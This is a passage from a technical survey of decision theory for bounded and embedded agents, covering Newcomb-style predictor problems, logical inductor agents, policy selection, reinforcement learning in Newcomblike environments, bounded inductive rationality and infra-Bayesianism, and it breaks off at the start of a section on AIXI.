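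In the other case, the predictor has the limited search through ZFC, and the agent has the unlimited search through PA. PA can prove how the predictor's search ends and therefore what is in box B. If the box is full, PA proves that two-boxing yields $1,001,000, which is the first payoff the agent looks for. If it is empty, the best payoff PA can prove is $1,000, for two-boxing. ZFC has a short proof that the agent two-boxes either way, so the predictor leaves the box empty. *agent simulates predictor using second level oracles* finds the same success and failure with idealised agents that consult oracles.

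### The order of computation

The payoffs in these cases differ because of which party has settled its answer by the time the other works that answer out. The order of physical events can't explain the difference, since the predictor fills or empties the box before the agent arrives in every case.

| Order of computation | Box B | Agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's program settles on one box without knowing the prediction, and the predictor works this out | Full | $1,000,000 |
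| The predictor settles its prediction from the agent's general method, and the agent works out the prediction before choosing | Empty | $1,000 |
| The agent settles early on a policy of taking one box, the predictor works this out, and the agent then works out the prediction | Full | $1,000,000 |

The agent in the last row has as much computing power as the one in the second. It still learns what is in box B, but only after committing to a policy that doesn't respond to that knowledge.

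A variant with an explicit time limit shows why the agent has to decide early. The predictor simulates the agent for *N* steps and assumes that it will take both boxes if it hasn't finished by then. An agent that first simulates the predictor to the end needs more than *N* steps, because that includes the predictor's own *N*-step simulation, so it finds box B empty. An agent that takes one box within *N* steps gets the million, even if it could have run for a billion more steps.

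The agent does badly because it waits for the result of simulating the predictor before deciding anything. Being able to run the predictor is therefore not harmful in itself. The agent needs a rule for when to decide, and that rule has to work while the agent is still uncertain about the prediction.

### Choosing by a logical inductor's expectations

A logical inductor can supply probabilities for an agent in this position, since it prices mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, examines the most direct way to turn those prices into choices. On day *n*, the agent $A_n$ takes the action with the highest expected utility, conditional on taking it:

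$$A_n = \underset{a}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \mathbb{E}_n\left(U_n \mid A_n = a\right).$$

Here $U_n$ is the utility the agent will receive, and $\mathbb{E}_n$ is the expectation implied by the inductor's prices on day *n*. The rule is a form of EDT with logical uncertainty.

Garrabrant's first obstacle is that the agent cannot observe the results of actions it doesn't take. Even in the five-and-ten problem, this agent may take the five forever. Suppose one trader starts with most of the money in the inductor's market. It bets that taking the five yields five dollars, which is true, and that taking the ten yields nothing. The second bet applies only if the agent takes the ten, so the market cancels it each time the agent takes the five. The trader never loses money on its false claim and can repeat it every day. A reader suggested giving more money to traders who bet on the neglected action,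 but Sam Eisenstat replied that the bad trader would still lose nothing as long as its bets were cancelled. He added that an inductor that respects proofs can avoid the error in this simple problem. However, the rule is intended for problems where the agent can't prove what its actions yield and has to generalise from experience.

Occasional random exploration gives the agent experience of taking the ten. In Garrabrant's version, the agent takes any action whose probability falls below a small number ε, and otherwise maximises as before. This agent learns to take the ten nearly always. But the random actions may be disastrous in other problems, and they can still mislead the agent when something else is trying to predict it.

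Garrabrant shows this with a small version of Newcomb's problem. The agent takes either $5 or $10, and it also receives $100 multiplied by the probability *p* that the inductor gave to its taking the $5. The predictor is thus the agent's own inductor, so it knows exactly as much as the agent. The agent can read *p* off the prices, which makes its two conditional expectations

$$5 + 100p \quad \text{and} \quad 10 + 100p.$$

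Taking the $10 looks better by $5 whatever *p* is. The agent finds the same difference when it explores, because the inductor can't predict which days those will be, so *p* is no higher on the days when the agent happens to take the $5. The agent ends up almost always taking the $10. If it explores 1 per cent of the time, it averages about $10.95 a day, whereas an agent that took the $5 on 99 per cent of days would average $104.05.

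An agent that can simulate its predictor is in the same position, except that its predictor knows even less than the agent does. The agent can calculate the predictor's probability and then treat it as fixed. If the predictor could foresee the random acts, the agent would learn the opposite, because the reward would then follow even an occasional choice of the $5.

The second obstacle is that the agent cannot be updateless about its computations. Garrabrant's example gives the agent a secret bit, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a predictor that is much more powerful but doesn't know the bit. The agent again takes $5 or $10. If the bit is 1, it also receives $100 multiplied by the predictor's probability that it would have taken the $5 if the bit had been 0. The best policy is to take the $5 when the bit is 0 and the $10 when it is 1, which is worth 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 110 = $57.50 on average.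 But when the bit is 0, the agent gains nothing from being predicted to take the $5, and when the bit is 1, it can't affect what it would have done if the bit had been 0. So it takes the $10 in both cases and receives only $10.

Before it learned the bit, the agent would have wanted to commit to the better policy, so it has a reason to replace its own decision rule. Garrabrant compares this to people who behave the same way whether or not they know a secret, to avoid revealing which is true, even when this hurts them socially. A Bayesian agent could choose a policy using its prior. A logical inductor's early prices are not a prior in this sense, because it doesn't get its later prices by conditioning the early ones on new information.

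### Asymptotic decision theory

Asymptotic decision theory (ADT) was an attempt to do without both exploration and conditional expectations of this kind. It uses *embedders*, which are functions that take an agent as input and return a payoff. An embedder for Newcomb's problem might put a given program in the agent's place and also let the predictor reason about that program. Asking what would happen with another program in that place is then an ordinary question about a function with a different input. *Where does ADT Go Wrong?* describes how the theory works:

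1. The agent has a list of possible embedders and a list of strategies it could imitate.
2. It keeps the embedders that return its real payoff when it puts *itself* in as the input.
3. It chooses the remaining embedder that promises the highest payoff.
4. It imitates the strategy that does best in that embedder.

ADT gives the right answer when the agent can simulate its predictor. Even a weak predictor can predict what a program that always takes one box will do, so that program gets $1,000,000 in the embedder. A program that always takes both boxes gets $1,000. So the ADT agent copies the program that takes one box, and the predictor learns to predict this.

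The theory can lead both players to crash in the game of chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. In one version, a driver gets 0.8 for swerving, 1 for going straight while the other swerves, and 0 if they crash. One embedder assigns a strategy to the first driver and has the second driver respond to it. The second driver swerves against a driver who always goes straight, so going straight has a payoff of 1 under this embedder. The embedder passes the check because it describes the real game when the input is the ADT agent itself. If the second driver is also an ADT agent, both choose as if they moved first, so both go straight and crash.

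This result is disputed. If the agents crashed repeatedly, an embedder that kept predicting a payoff of 1 for them would fail the check, and they would stop using it. Whether it keeps predicting this depends on how one defines the simulated opponent and which embedders the theory allows. *Where does ADT Go Wrong?* proposes a stricter check, in which the embedder must return the real payoff for the strategy the agent finally selects. According to the post, this would probably turn ADT back into something like the rule Garrabrant examined, which takes both boxes when it can simulate its predictor.

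ADT is also limited to a finite list of embedders. With an infinite list, its optimism could make the agent keep pressing a button that gives it electric shocks, because some embedder would always predict that the next press brings a reward. ADT also refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging. *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* later strengthened the check and proved that the agent does well in environments it never rules out, but only under several extra conditions.

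### Policy selection

Another way to fix the order of computation is to split the agent's thinking into a short stage and a long one. Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, defines the method for a logical inductor. Let *f* be a slowly growing function such as the logarithm. On problem *n*, the agent does the following:

1. It runs the inductor for only *f*(*n*) days.
2. It considers a list of policies, each of which is a program that takes the inductor's prices on day *n* as input and returns an action.
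3. It uses the early prices to estimate the utility of following each policy, and selects the policy with the highest estimate, or now and then a random one.
4. It runs the inductor on to day *n*, gives the resulting prices to the selected policy, and takes the action that the policy returns.

In symbols, with $m = f(n)$ and $\mathcal{P}_n$ for the list of policies, the agent normally selects

$$\underset{p \in \mathcal{P}_n}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \mathbb{E}_m\big(U(x) \mid f(x) = m \,\wedge\, \text{policy}(x) = p\big).$$

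The early market estimates the payoff for an unspecified problem *x* instead of for *n*, because *n* may be too long a number for the market to have prices for sentences that mention it. If *n* is 1,000,000 and *f* is the logarithm to base 2, the agent selects its policy on about day 20. The list of policies also has to grow slowly, because otherwise the policy with the highest estimate would often be one whose payoff the market had overestimated.

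In the problem with the weak predictor, suppose the agent can run the inductor to day *n*, but the predictor can run it only to an earlier day *g*(*n*). The predictor fills box B if it assigns one-boxing a probability of at least 95 per cent. Policy selection works if *f*(*n*) is small enough compared with *g*(*n*) for the predictor to reproduce the first stage. On day *f*(*n*), when the agent selects its policy, it doesn't yet know the prediction, and its inductor assigns a high probability to the prediction matching the selected policy. One-boxing therefore looks far better than two-boxing, so the agent selects it. The predictor works this out and fills the box. By day *n* the agent can calculate that the box is full, but it still follows its policy and takes only box B.

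The agent can earn about $50 more on average by one-boxing with a probability just above 95 per cent. If the predictor instead puts in $1,000,000 multiplied by the agent's probability of one-boxing, each percentage point of two-boxing gains the agent $10 and costs it $10,000, so it always takes one box.

The digit-of-π problem works similarly. As long as the early market can't calculate the digit, it gives odd and even roughly equal probabilities. The agent therefore selects a policy of paying if the digit is even, and it pays when the long stage reveals that the digit is even. If *q* is the early probability that the digit is odd, this policy is worth 10,000 × *q* − 100 × (1 − *q*), which is positive whenever *q* is above about 0.0099. So the agent selects it unless it is already about 99 per cent sure that the digit is even.

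An agent that uses policy selection also responds correctly to the termite letter from the section on Newcomb's problem. It refuses to pay, because the house is equally likely to have termites whether its policy is to pay or to refuse. It also takes the $10 in the five-and-ten problem, because it sometimes selects a policy at random and so learns what taking the $10 is worth.

The method gives a partial answer to what "if I had chosen otherwise" could mean. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* argues that if the agent goes back to a stage when it knew less, ordinary conditional probabilities give it something close to the view of an outsider who can swap one agent for another. Each stage gives a slightly different set of hypotheticals, and no set is uniquely correct. This avoids defining counterpossibles, but the agent has to choose a stage.

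### How long to think first

Demski calls policy selection "just a dirty trick" because it gives no guidance on choosing *f*. Using a fixed logical prior raises the same problem of when to stop thinking. The agent must select its policy after its beliefs have become sensible but before it learns anything it would do better to ignore.

Too little thought leads to bad policies because a logical inductor's guarantees hold only in the long run. Its first prices may depend mostly on which traders started with the most money, and the policy selected using those prices determines how the agent uses everything it learns later. One possible policy is to think for longer and then take the action that looks best. If the early prices accurately reflected how unreliable they were, the agent could select this policy whenever it had no good reason to commit to anything more definite. But nothing guarantees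 that early prices are accurate about this either.

Some problems may have no suitable stage. Demski describes an agent whose creator ran its program only after checking that it would plant flowers. The agent dislikes planting flowers, but would rather plant them than never exist. If it doesn't yet know whether it exists, it will select a policy of planting. But if the inductor starts out with facts about the agent's existence, the agent will know from the beginning that its creator ran it, and will see no benefit in planting.

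In the discussion of the post, Richard Ngo suggested that the agent could use a still earlier stage, *f*(*f*(*n*)), to decide how to use stage *f*(*n*). Martín Soto replied that extra stages give more protection against learning too much, but also give more power to a very early and ignorant market. He thinks the problem has no general solution, because an agent can know exactly which information to ignore only if it has already thought about it or was lucky in its initial beliefs. He seems right about methods that must work in every environment. One could still look for an *f* that works in the environments an agent is likely to meet, and Demski proposes drawing on people's intuitions about what to ignore.

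Demski also thinks the method fails in Troll Bridge for every choice of *f* that keeps growing. The troll blows up the bridge when the agent crosses by exploring, and the early market will eventually find the proof that crossing is bad. He had not checked this argument in detail. Paul Christiano doubted it and asked what would happen if a trader with 90 per cent of the initial money wanted to cross. Demski answered that the trader would lose its money as soon as the proof appeared, at least in an inductor that immediately gives proved sentences probability 1.

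### Whether the agent should take both boxes

One objection to the agent-simulates-predictor problem is that it rewards agents for being easy to predict. Under a common test, a decision problem is fair only if agents who make the same choice get the same payoff, and this problem can fail that test. A short program that always takes one box finds the box full, but a program that makes the same choice after a calculation too long for the predictor to follow may find it empty.

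The test isn't a reliable guide, though. Omega could predict which of two boxes a particular decision theory would recommend and put $1,000 in the other. Everyone who takes the same box gets the same amount, but the problem is rigged against that theory. The weak predictor tries to predict the choice and fails only when the agent makes this too difficult, so it isn't rigged against any theory. Employers and business partners also have to judge people whose reasoning they can't fully follow, so an agent that can make itself predictable has an advantage. The case does show that doing well may depend on how an agent reaches its choice as well as on the choice itself.

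A causal decision theorist can say that the agent moves after the predictor and should take both boxes. Pollock (2009), in *A resource-bounded agent addresses the newcomb problem*, argues that a complete argument about Newcomb's problem has to consider how the predictor makes its prediction, and that this supports a form of causal decision theory. Taking both boxes is clearly right if the predictor makes a fixed guess that nothing in the agent's program affects, because the agent can't influence the guess by deciding early and one-boxing only loses it $1,000. In the agent-simulates-predictor problem, the prediction does depend on the agent's program, so an agent that selects its policy early enough changes the prediction. An agent that runs the predictor before selecting a policy is in the same position as someone who sees into box B in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, and the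 same dispute applies.

Another argument for two-boxing in the proof-based case is that the agent, which reasons in PA, can't prove that the predictor is reliable, because it can't prove that ZFC, the predictor's system, is consistent. A reader of *agents that can predict their newcomb predictor* accepts that two-boxing may be right for such an agent, but still finds the agent's hypotheticals suspicious. PA proves that one-boxing yields nothing, and doesn't prove that it yields $1,000,000. The agent therefore rejects one-boxing because the box is empty, but the predictor left the box empty because it predicted that the agent would reject one-boxing.

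A weak predictor can be accurate, but its accuracy depends on the agent's policy. An agent that can run the predictor could always do the opposite of what it predicts. However, an agent that wants the million has no reason to do this, and one that did so systematically could not expect a full box.

### Two agents that both want to choose first

Policy selection puts the agent's decision ahead of the predictor's, which works because the predictor has no plans of its own. But two policy-selecting agents may each try to choose before the other. In the game of chicken, if one agent selects its policy at a much earlier stage, the other can work out that policy and respond to it. The first agent selects "go straight" and gets 1, and the second swerves and gets 0.8. The second would have done better by choosing before the first, which in turn gives the first a reason to choose even earlier.

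With each step back, an agent knows less and has a harder task, because it has to choose a whole policy and also foresee how its opponent will respond. If both agents choose at the same stage, neither can calculate the other's policy. If each expects the other to give way, they crash. This is the commitment race from the previous section, with the agents competing over the length of the first stage.

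Demski doesn't know what would happen between such agents, but expects it to depend heavily on whether they use the same *f*. He suggests that in the prisoner's dilemma they might behave roughly like two NicerBots. Since NicerBot is not a best response to itself, they might keep moving around that point without reaching an equilibrium.

He also notes that their policies could depend on mathematical facts unrelated to the game. In chicken, two agents could use the parity of some remote digit of π to decide who swerves, which would avoid every crash and give each an average of 0.9. They would first have to settle on the same digit and the same rule for reading it, and there is little reason to expect two markets at an early stage to agree on either.

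## Learning agents that meet the same predictor many times

Policy selection relies on beliefs that an agent forms before it has much experience. An agent could instead play Newcomb's problem thousands of times and choose whichever action has paid best so far, without having to prove anything about its own program or simulate the predictor. However, standard learning methods assume that a payoff depends only on the situation and the action taken. In Newcomb's problem, the payoff also depends on how likely the agent was to take that action, because that probability affects the predictor's response.

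*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) uses self-driving cars to illustrate the difficulty. Suppose a car picks at random each day between careful and aggressive driving, and other drivers can't tell which it has picked. Careful driving will probably do better in this trial, because it prevents accidents and takes only slightly longer. But once people know that such cars are always careful, some will cut in front of them, and journeys will take longer than they did in the trial. The exploring security guard in the section on the five-and-ten problem was misled in the same way.

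### Payoffs that depend on the policy

Bell and colleagues model these cases as "Newcomblike decision processes". In a Markov decision process, the usual model of a learning agent's environment, the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state and the reward. In a Newcomblike process, these probabilities also depend on the agent's policy, which here is the probability of each action in each state. The simplest examples have a single state, and the agent cares only about the current round, so it has no reason to take one box just to make a predictor who watches it more likely to fill the box next time.

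In their version of Newcomb's problem, a full box B is worth 10 and box A is worth 5. The predictor knows the probability *p* that the agent will one-box, but not how the agent's random draw will turn out, and it fills box B with probability *p*. The expected rewards of the two actions are

$$q(\text{one box}) = 10p, \qquad q(\text{two boxes}) = 5 + 10p.$$

An agent that follows this policy receives an average reward of *p* × 10*p* + (1 − *p*)(5 + 10*p*) = 5 + 5*p*. The best policy is therefore to one-box every time, for a reward of 10. Yet at every value of *p*, two-boxing gives a reward 5 higher than one-boxing.

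Value-based learners keep an estimate *Q* of what each action is worth in each state. After each round, they move the estimate for the action they took part of the way towards the reward they received. They mostly take the action with the highest estimate and sometimes explore. Bell and colleagues prove a theorem about learners that meet two conditions:

- the probability of taking an action with (nearly) the highest estimate tends to 1;
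- if the policy settles down, the estimates tend to the true values of the actions under that policy.

If the policy of such a learner converges, the limit is *strongly ratifiable*, which means that every action it takes with positive probability is optimal given that the agent follows that policy. The term comes from a doctrine in philosophical decision theory that a choice is rational only if it still looks best once the agent is confident of making it. The proof is that if the limiting policy took an action worse than another under that same policy, the estimates would eventually show this, and the learner would move away from the policy.

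In this version of Newcomb's problem, the only strongly ratifiable policy is to always take both boxes. A learner whose policy converges therefore earns 5 per round when it could have earned 10.

The theorem covers the widely used methods Q-learning, SARSA and Expected SARSA when they store their estimates in a table. The learner must keep exploring every action and use suitable learning rates, and the environment's response must vary continuously with the policy. The theorem also covers learners that use a neural network if their estimates become accurate. Bell and colleagues leave open how methods that adjust the policy directly or build a model of the environment behave.

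A learner that stops exploring needs accurate estimates only for the actions it keeps taking. Its limiting policy must then satisfy a weaker condition, that all the actions it takes have equal value. Any policy that always takes the same action, such as one-boxing, meets this condition. Such a learner may continue to one-box, but only because it has stopped trying two-boxing, and it could get stuck on a bad action for the same reason.

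The result also depends on what the predictor can foresee. If it predicts each act with a fixed accuracy, the problem becomes an ordinary Markov decision process. If that accuracy is high enough, the agent learns to one-box because one-boxing earns more on average. Bell and colleagues think their version is more realistic for artificial agents, which can act pseudo-randomly while their source code reveals the probabilities.

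### When learning never settles

The theorem applies only if the policy converges, and the policy may not converge. In Death in Damascus, a problem that Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced in the 1970s, an agent can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Death has predicted which city the agent will be in and is waiting there. Suppose survival is worth 10 and the agent stays with probability *d*. Staying is worth 10 × (1 − *d*) and fleeing is worth 10 × *d*, so the two are equal only when *d* is a half. Staying with probability a half is the best policy, with an average reward of 5, and the only strongly ratifiable one.

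Bell and colleagues prove that at least one strongly ratifiable policy exists whenever the environment responds continuously to the policy, but a learner may be unable to reach it. In the Death in Damascus problem, the ratifiable policy is to choose Aleppo and Damascus with equal probability. An "epsilon-greedy" learner can't do this, because it takes the action with the highest estimate except for a small probability of exploring. If it favours Aleppo, Death usually goes there too, and Damascus begins to look better. The same happens in reverse once it favours Damascus, so its policy can never converge.

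A "softmax" learner can mix evenly, because it chooses each action with a probability that rises smoothly with the action's estimated value. Bell and colleagues tested one in a variant where dying in Aleppo is still worth 5, so the best policy is to flee with probability 2/3. The learner reliably found this policy if it reduced its randomness slowly enough. They also constructed a three-action problem in which even a softmax learner almost surely never converges. The only strongly ratifiable policy is again to mix evenly, but the rewards push the learner away from that policy when it gets close.

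Another example is rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who copies the agent's probabilities, where a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. In simulations, epsilon-greedy learners moved from one action to another in cycles that kept getting longer, so even the overall share of rounds spent on each action didn't seem to settle. Bell and colleagues conjecture that neither kind of learner converges in this game.

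They prove that if those shares converge, always playing any one action with a positive share must be as good as always playing any other. The proof covers problems with one state and learners whose policies become nearly deterministic. Both cities in Death in Damascus meet this condition, since an agent who always goes to the same city always dies.

The problem arises because the learner assigns values to actions, while the environment responds to its policy. A learner could instead estimate what each policy earns. In the Newcomb example, a long run would earn 10 per round with *p* = 1 and 5 per round with *p* = 0. Bell and colleagues mention work on learning rewards as a function of the policy, which in principle avoids the problem, but say it is unclear how practical this is.

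### Hypotheses that promise a reward

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes an agent that faces a sequence of decision problems, picks an option in each, and receives a reward between 0 and 1. The agent tries to maximise only the current reward. The theory defines a reward only for the option the agent takes.

They motivate this with a problem in which option *a*<sub>0</sub> always pays 1/2, and option *a*<sub>1</sub> pays 1 if the agent's program chooses *a*<sub>0</sub> on this problem and 0 otherwise. A deterministic agent that knew the value of both options and took the better one would contradict itself. If it were going to take *a*<sub>0</sub>, then *a*<sub>1</sub> would be worth 1, so it would take *a*<sub>1</sub> instead. But *a*<sub>1</sub> pays 0 whenever the agent takes it.

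In each round, the agent makes a choice and estimates the reward it will get. It also considers a set of hypotheses, such as all those that a computer can evaluate within some time limit. Each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. Oesterheld and colleagues call the agent a boundedly rational inductive agent if it satisfies two requirements:

- **No overestimation.** In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than its rewards.
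- **Coverage.** If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent tests it by following its recommendation, and the hypothesis does badly enough on these tests to justify rejecting it.

The hypothesis's record after *T* rounds measures how badly it does. If *M* is the set of rounds in which the agent tests it, $r_t$ the reward and $h_t$ the promise, the record is

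$$\sum_{t \in M,\; t \leq T} (r_t - h_t).$$

If the agent keeps rejecting the hypothesis, this sum must fall towards minus infinity over the rounds in which it does so.

The requirements settle the problem above as follows:

1. One hypothesis always recommends *a*<sub>0</sub> and promises 1/2. It keeps this promise exactly, so its record stays at 0 and the agent can reject it only finitely often. From some round on, the agent's estimate is therefore at least 1/2.
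2. Because the agent doesn't overestimate, its average reward must also be at least 1/2 in the long run.
3. Taking *a*<sub>1</sub> always brings 0, so the agent must take *a*<sub>0</sub> in a share of rounds that tends to 1.

A rival hypothesis may recommend *a*<sub>1</sub> and promise 1. It loses 1 on every test, so the agent is justified in rejecting it. The agent never needs to know what reward *a*<sub>1</sub> would have given in a round when it took *a*<sub>0</sub>.

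The coverage requirement also prevents the error that Garrabrant found in agents that use a logical inductor. Such an agent can keep taking five dollars instead of ten because of a trader's untested, pessimistic claim about taking the ten. Under the coverage requirement, that claim has no effect. If a hypothesis recommends taking the ten dollars and predicts a reward of ten, while the agent expects only five, the agent has to test the hypothesis and finds that the prediction is correct.

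In Newcomb's problem, the agent similarly learns to take one box if the predictor always foresees its choice. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the agent can easily identify an option that pays at least *L* whenever it takes it, its long-run average reward is at least *L*. One-boxing is such an option, since it pays $1,000,000 every time, while two-boxing pays $1,000. This argument requires the predictor to foresee each choice, including those the agent makes to test an option. If the predictor responds only to the agent's habits, as in Bell and colleagues' version, one-boxing pays little to an agent that usually two-boxes, and the theorem no longer guarantees the larger reward.

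One can build such an agent by holding an auction among the hypotheses in each round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it predicts, up to the money it has. The winner determines the agent's choice and reward estimate, pays its bid and receives the actual reward. A hypothesis that predicts too much reward runs out of money, but every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, for example 1/(*n* × *i*²) for hypothesis *i* in round *n*. Each hypothesis's allowances add up without limit, so even one that has run out of money can eventually bid enough to be tested again. The total allowance per round tends to 0, so these tests don't cause lasting overestimation.

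The agent unavoidably needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers. Otherwise, a hypothesis could calculate the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise the maximum reward. The agent would never follow that recommendation, so it would never test the hypothesis.

Many theories of learning instead require an agent to minimise regret, the difference between its reward and the reward of the best available option. Oesterheld and colleagues object that this can lower the agent's reward. In their example, an agent picks option 1 with probability *p*. Option 1 pays 1/4 + *p*/2, and option 2 pays *p*/4 more. Always picking option 1 earns 3/4 but has a regret of 1/4, because option 2 would have paid 1. Always picking option 2 earns only 1/4, with no regret. An agent that minimises regret therefore gives up two thirds of the reward it could have earned.

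The theory's guarantees are weaker when two such agents play each other. They can learn to cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, although neither considers the effect on later rounds. But they can also converge on almost any other pattern of play that gives each player more than it could guarantee for itself. Like logical induction, the theory gives no guarantee about any particular round.

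### Planning for the worst case

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy developed with Alex Appel, starts from the problem that a Bayesian learner has guarantees only if one of its hypotheses describes the environment exactly. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy argues that this condition fails when the environment contains something that predicts the agent. The agent has to work with all its hypotheses, so each must be simpler than the agent, and none can contain an exact model of it.

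The remedy is to allow hypotheses that describe only part of the world. Suppose the world is an endless sequence of bits. One hypothesis is that every even-numbered bit is 0, with no claim about the others. It corresponds to the set of *all* probability distributions that make the even-numbered bits 0. In general, a hypothesis is a convex set of distributions, which means it contains every mixture of its members. The agent finds each policy's minimum expected utility over the set and chooses the policy with the highest minimum. If it has several hypotheses, it averages these minimums for each policy, weighted by its prior, and chooses the policy with the highest average.

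For Newcomb's problem, the agent can use a hypothesis on which the predictor may predict anything. Under that hypothesis alone, the worst case for a one-boxer is an empty box, so Kosoy adds that the agent receives infinite utility if its act ever contradicts the prediction.

| | Predicted one box | Predicted two boxes | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One box, without the clause** | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 |
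| **Two boxes, without the clause** | 1,001,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| **One box, with the clause** | 1,000,000 | ∞ | 1,000,000 |
| **Two boxes, with the clause** | ∞ | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The agent takes both boxes without the clause. The clause ensures that a false prediction can never be the worst case, so the agent plans as if the predictor will be right and takes one box.

If the predictor never errs, an agent can expect infinite utility from any error and never see evidence against this belief, even though it seems deluded. Kosoy and Appel later replaced infinite utility with an empty set of distributions, which represents an impossible event. The lowest value over an empty set is infinite by convention, so the calculation is unchanged, but this version makes it clearer that the hypothesis rules out a false prediction. Both versions suit only predictors whose tested predictions are always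 right, since one visible error would refute them.

When the agent updates on an observation, it also has to keep two extra numbers, the earlier probability of its present branch and the expected utility from the other branches. If it only updated every distribution in the set, it would ignore the branch that didn't happen and refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging. With the extra numbers, it pays after the coin lands tails, as an updateless agent would, because the second number still includes what a paying agent would have won on heads.

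Kosoy says that an agent facing such a problem repeatedly will converge to the payoff of the best updateless policy, provided that its prior includes the relevant hypothesis. She describes the framework as the first complete mathematical formulation of updateless decision theory. In the interview, she also outlines but does not develop an extension to counterfactual muggings that depend on a digit of π. The agent would have a computer that it treats as part of its environment, so it could learn about mathematics by running programs.

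### Predictions that are never tested

An environment can also respond to what the agent would do in a situation that never arises. In *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021) study environments that do this by simulating the agent. They propose measuring how well an agent can reflect on itself by its average performance across many such environments.

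The basic infra-Bayesian agent can fail in such environments, for example in the transparent Newcomb problem. Suppose its policy is to take only box B if it sees the million, and both boxes if box B is empty. Its hypothesis allows for a predictor who wrongly expects it to take both boxes on seeing the million. This predictor leaves box B empty, and the agent takes both boxes for 1,000 dollars. Since the agent never sees a full box, it never contradicts the prediction and never receives the infinite utility. The policy's worst case is 1,000 dollars, the same as for always taking both boxes, so the agent has no reason to prefer it.

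This problem violates a condition that Kosoy and Appel call pseudocausality, which roughly requires that the outcome not depend on what the agent would do in a situation that has probability 0. The method does work if the predictor responds to what the agent would do on seeing an *empty* box. If the agent would take only box B even then, a predictor that expected otherwise would show it an empty box and turn out to be wrong, so even in the worst case the box is full.

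One could treat pseudocausality as a test of whether a decision problem is fair. Kosoy thinks this may be good enough, but describes two ways around it. One gives such situations an infinitesimal probability, which complicates the mathematics considerably. The other adds noise. If box B is full with some small probability ε whatever the predictor expects, an agent that would take only the full box has a chance of proving a mistaken predictor wrong. Since ε times infinite utility is still infinite, the mistaken prediction is no longer the worst case. The agent can get a similar effect by sometimes taking an action it didn't intend, though this slightly lowers its utility. Kosoy finds both methods "a little hacky", but notes that learning agents often need to explore anyway.

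All of this describes a dualistic agent. At the time of the interview, Kosoy had only a plan for extending the theory to embedded agents, which she later pursued as infra-Bayesian physicalism. In that theory, a hypothesis describes the physical world together with the results of computations, and the agent has no privileged input and output channels. The agent has to work out which programs the physical world is running and whether its own is among them. A predictor's simulation of the agent is another place where the agent's program runs.

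### Implementations and computing costs

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small infra-Bayesian agent and tested it on Newcomb's problem in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. A full box B is worth 10 and box A is worth 1. The predictor reads the agent's probability of one-boxing and has an accuracy α between 0.5 and 1. One-boxing earns 10α on average and two-boxing earns 1 + 10 × (1 − α), so one-boxing is better when α is above 0.55. The agent chose the better policy at each accuracy.

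This is weak evidence for the theory, because the agent was given the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy at the start, so it had nothing to learn. It succeeded because it compared whole policies. The experiment did not use infinite utility for false predictions.

In another of their experiments, the agent had to learn which of two options gave a reward more often, but in "risky" worlds the better option sometimes caused a loss of 1,000. When 99 per cent of worlds were risky, a Bayesian agent that was initially 99 per cent sure its world was safe had a catastrophe rate of 65 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for the infra-Bayesian agent. But when 99 per cent of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with an accurate prior. Planning for the worst case protects an agent with a bad prior but increases regret when the worst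 case is rare.

Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, examine how much computation this kind of learning takes. In each round, a learner picks an option, and an adversary picks any distribution of outcomes that the true hypothesis allows for that option. The learner doesn't know the true hypothesis. Its regret is the difference between what it earns and what it could have guaranteed itself if it had known the hypothesis but not the adversary's choices. Earlier work had shown that for a large class of such problems, regret over *T* rounds need only grow in proportion to √*T*, but did not bound the learner's computing time.

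Kosoy and Pathak prove that a learner can achieve this rate, up to logarithmic factors, in polynomial time if the problem is linear and meets some geometric conditions. Linear here means that the reward is a linear function of the option and the outcome, and that each hypothesis consists of linear equations linking the option to the average outcome. Over a million rounds, √*T* is 1,000, so the average loss per round is about a thousandth, ignoring constants and logarithms. No learner can do substantially better in the worst case.

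The Newcomb problem of Bell and colleagues has this form if the learner's "option" is the whole policy *p*. Let *y* be 1 if box B is full and 0 if it is empty. The expected reward is 5 × (1 − *p*) + 10*y*, and the true hypothesis is that *y* equals *p* on average. This makes the guaranteed reward 5 + 5*p*, so a learner with low regret ends up one-boxing nearly all the time. A learner that assigns values to single actions ends up two-boxing if it converges at all.

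The linear case seems close to the limit of what is feasible. Kosoy and Pathak show that several small generalisations of it are NP-hard, so no polynomial-time learner can handle them unless P = NP.

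## Bayesian agents whose world contains equally powerful agents

Infra-Bayesian hypotheses describe only part of the world. Another line of work uses hypotheses that describe the whole world and gives the agent unlimited computing power. Even such an agent may be unable to represent a world that contains another agent as powerful as itself. AIXI, the dualistic agent mentioned in the first section, has this problem.

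### AIXI

Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI in 2000 as an ideal of what a learning agent could achieve. At each step, the agent takes an action *a* and receives an observation *o* and a reward *r*. Demski and Garrabrant write its choice at step *k*, when the last step is *m*, as

$$a_k := \underset{a_k}{\operatorname{argmax}} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \big[r_k + \cdots + r_m\big] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

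The formula is easiest to read from right to left:

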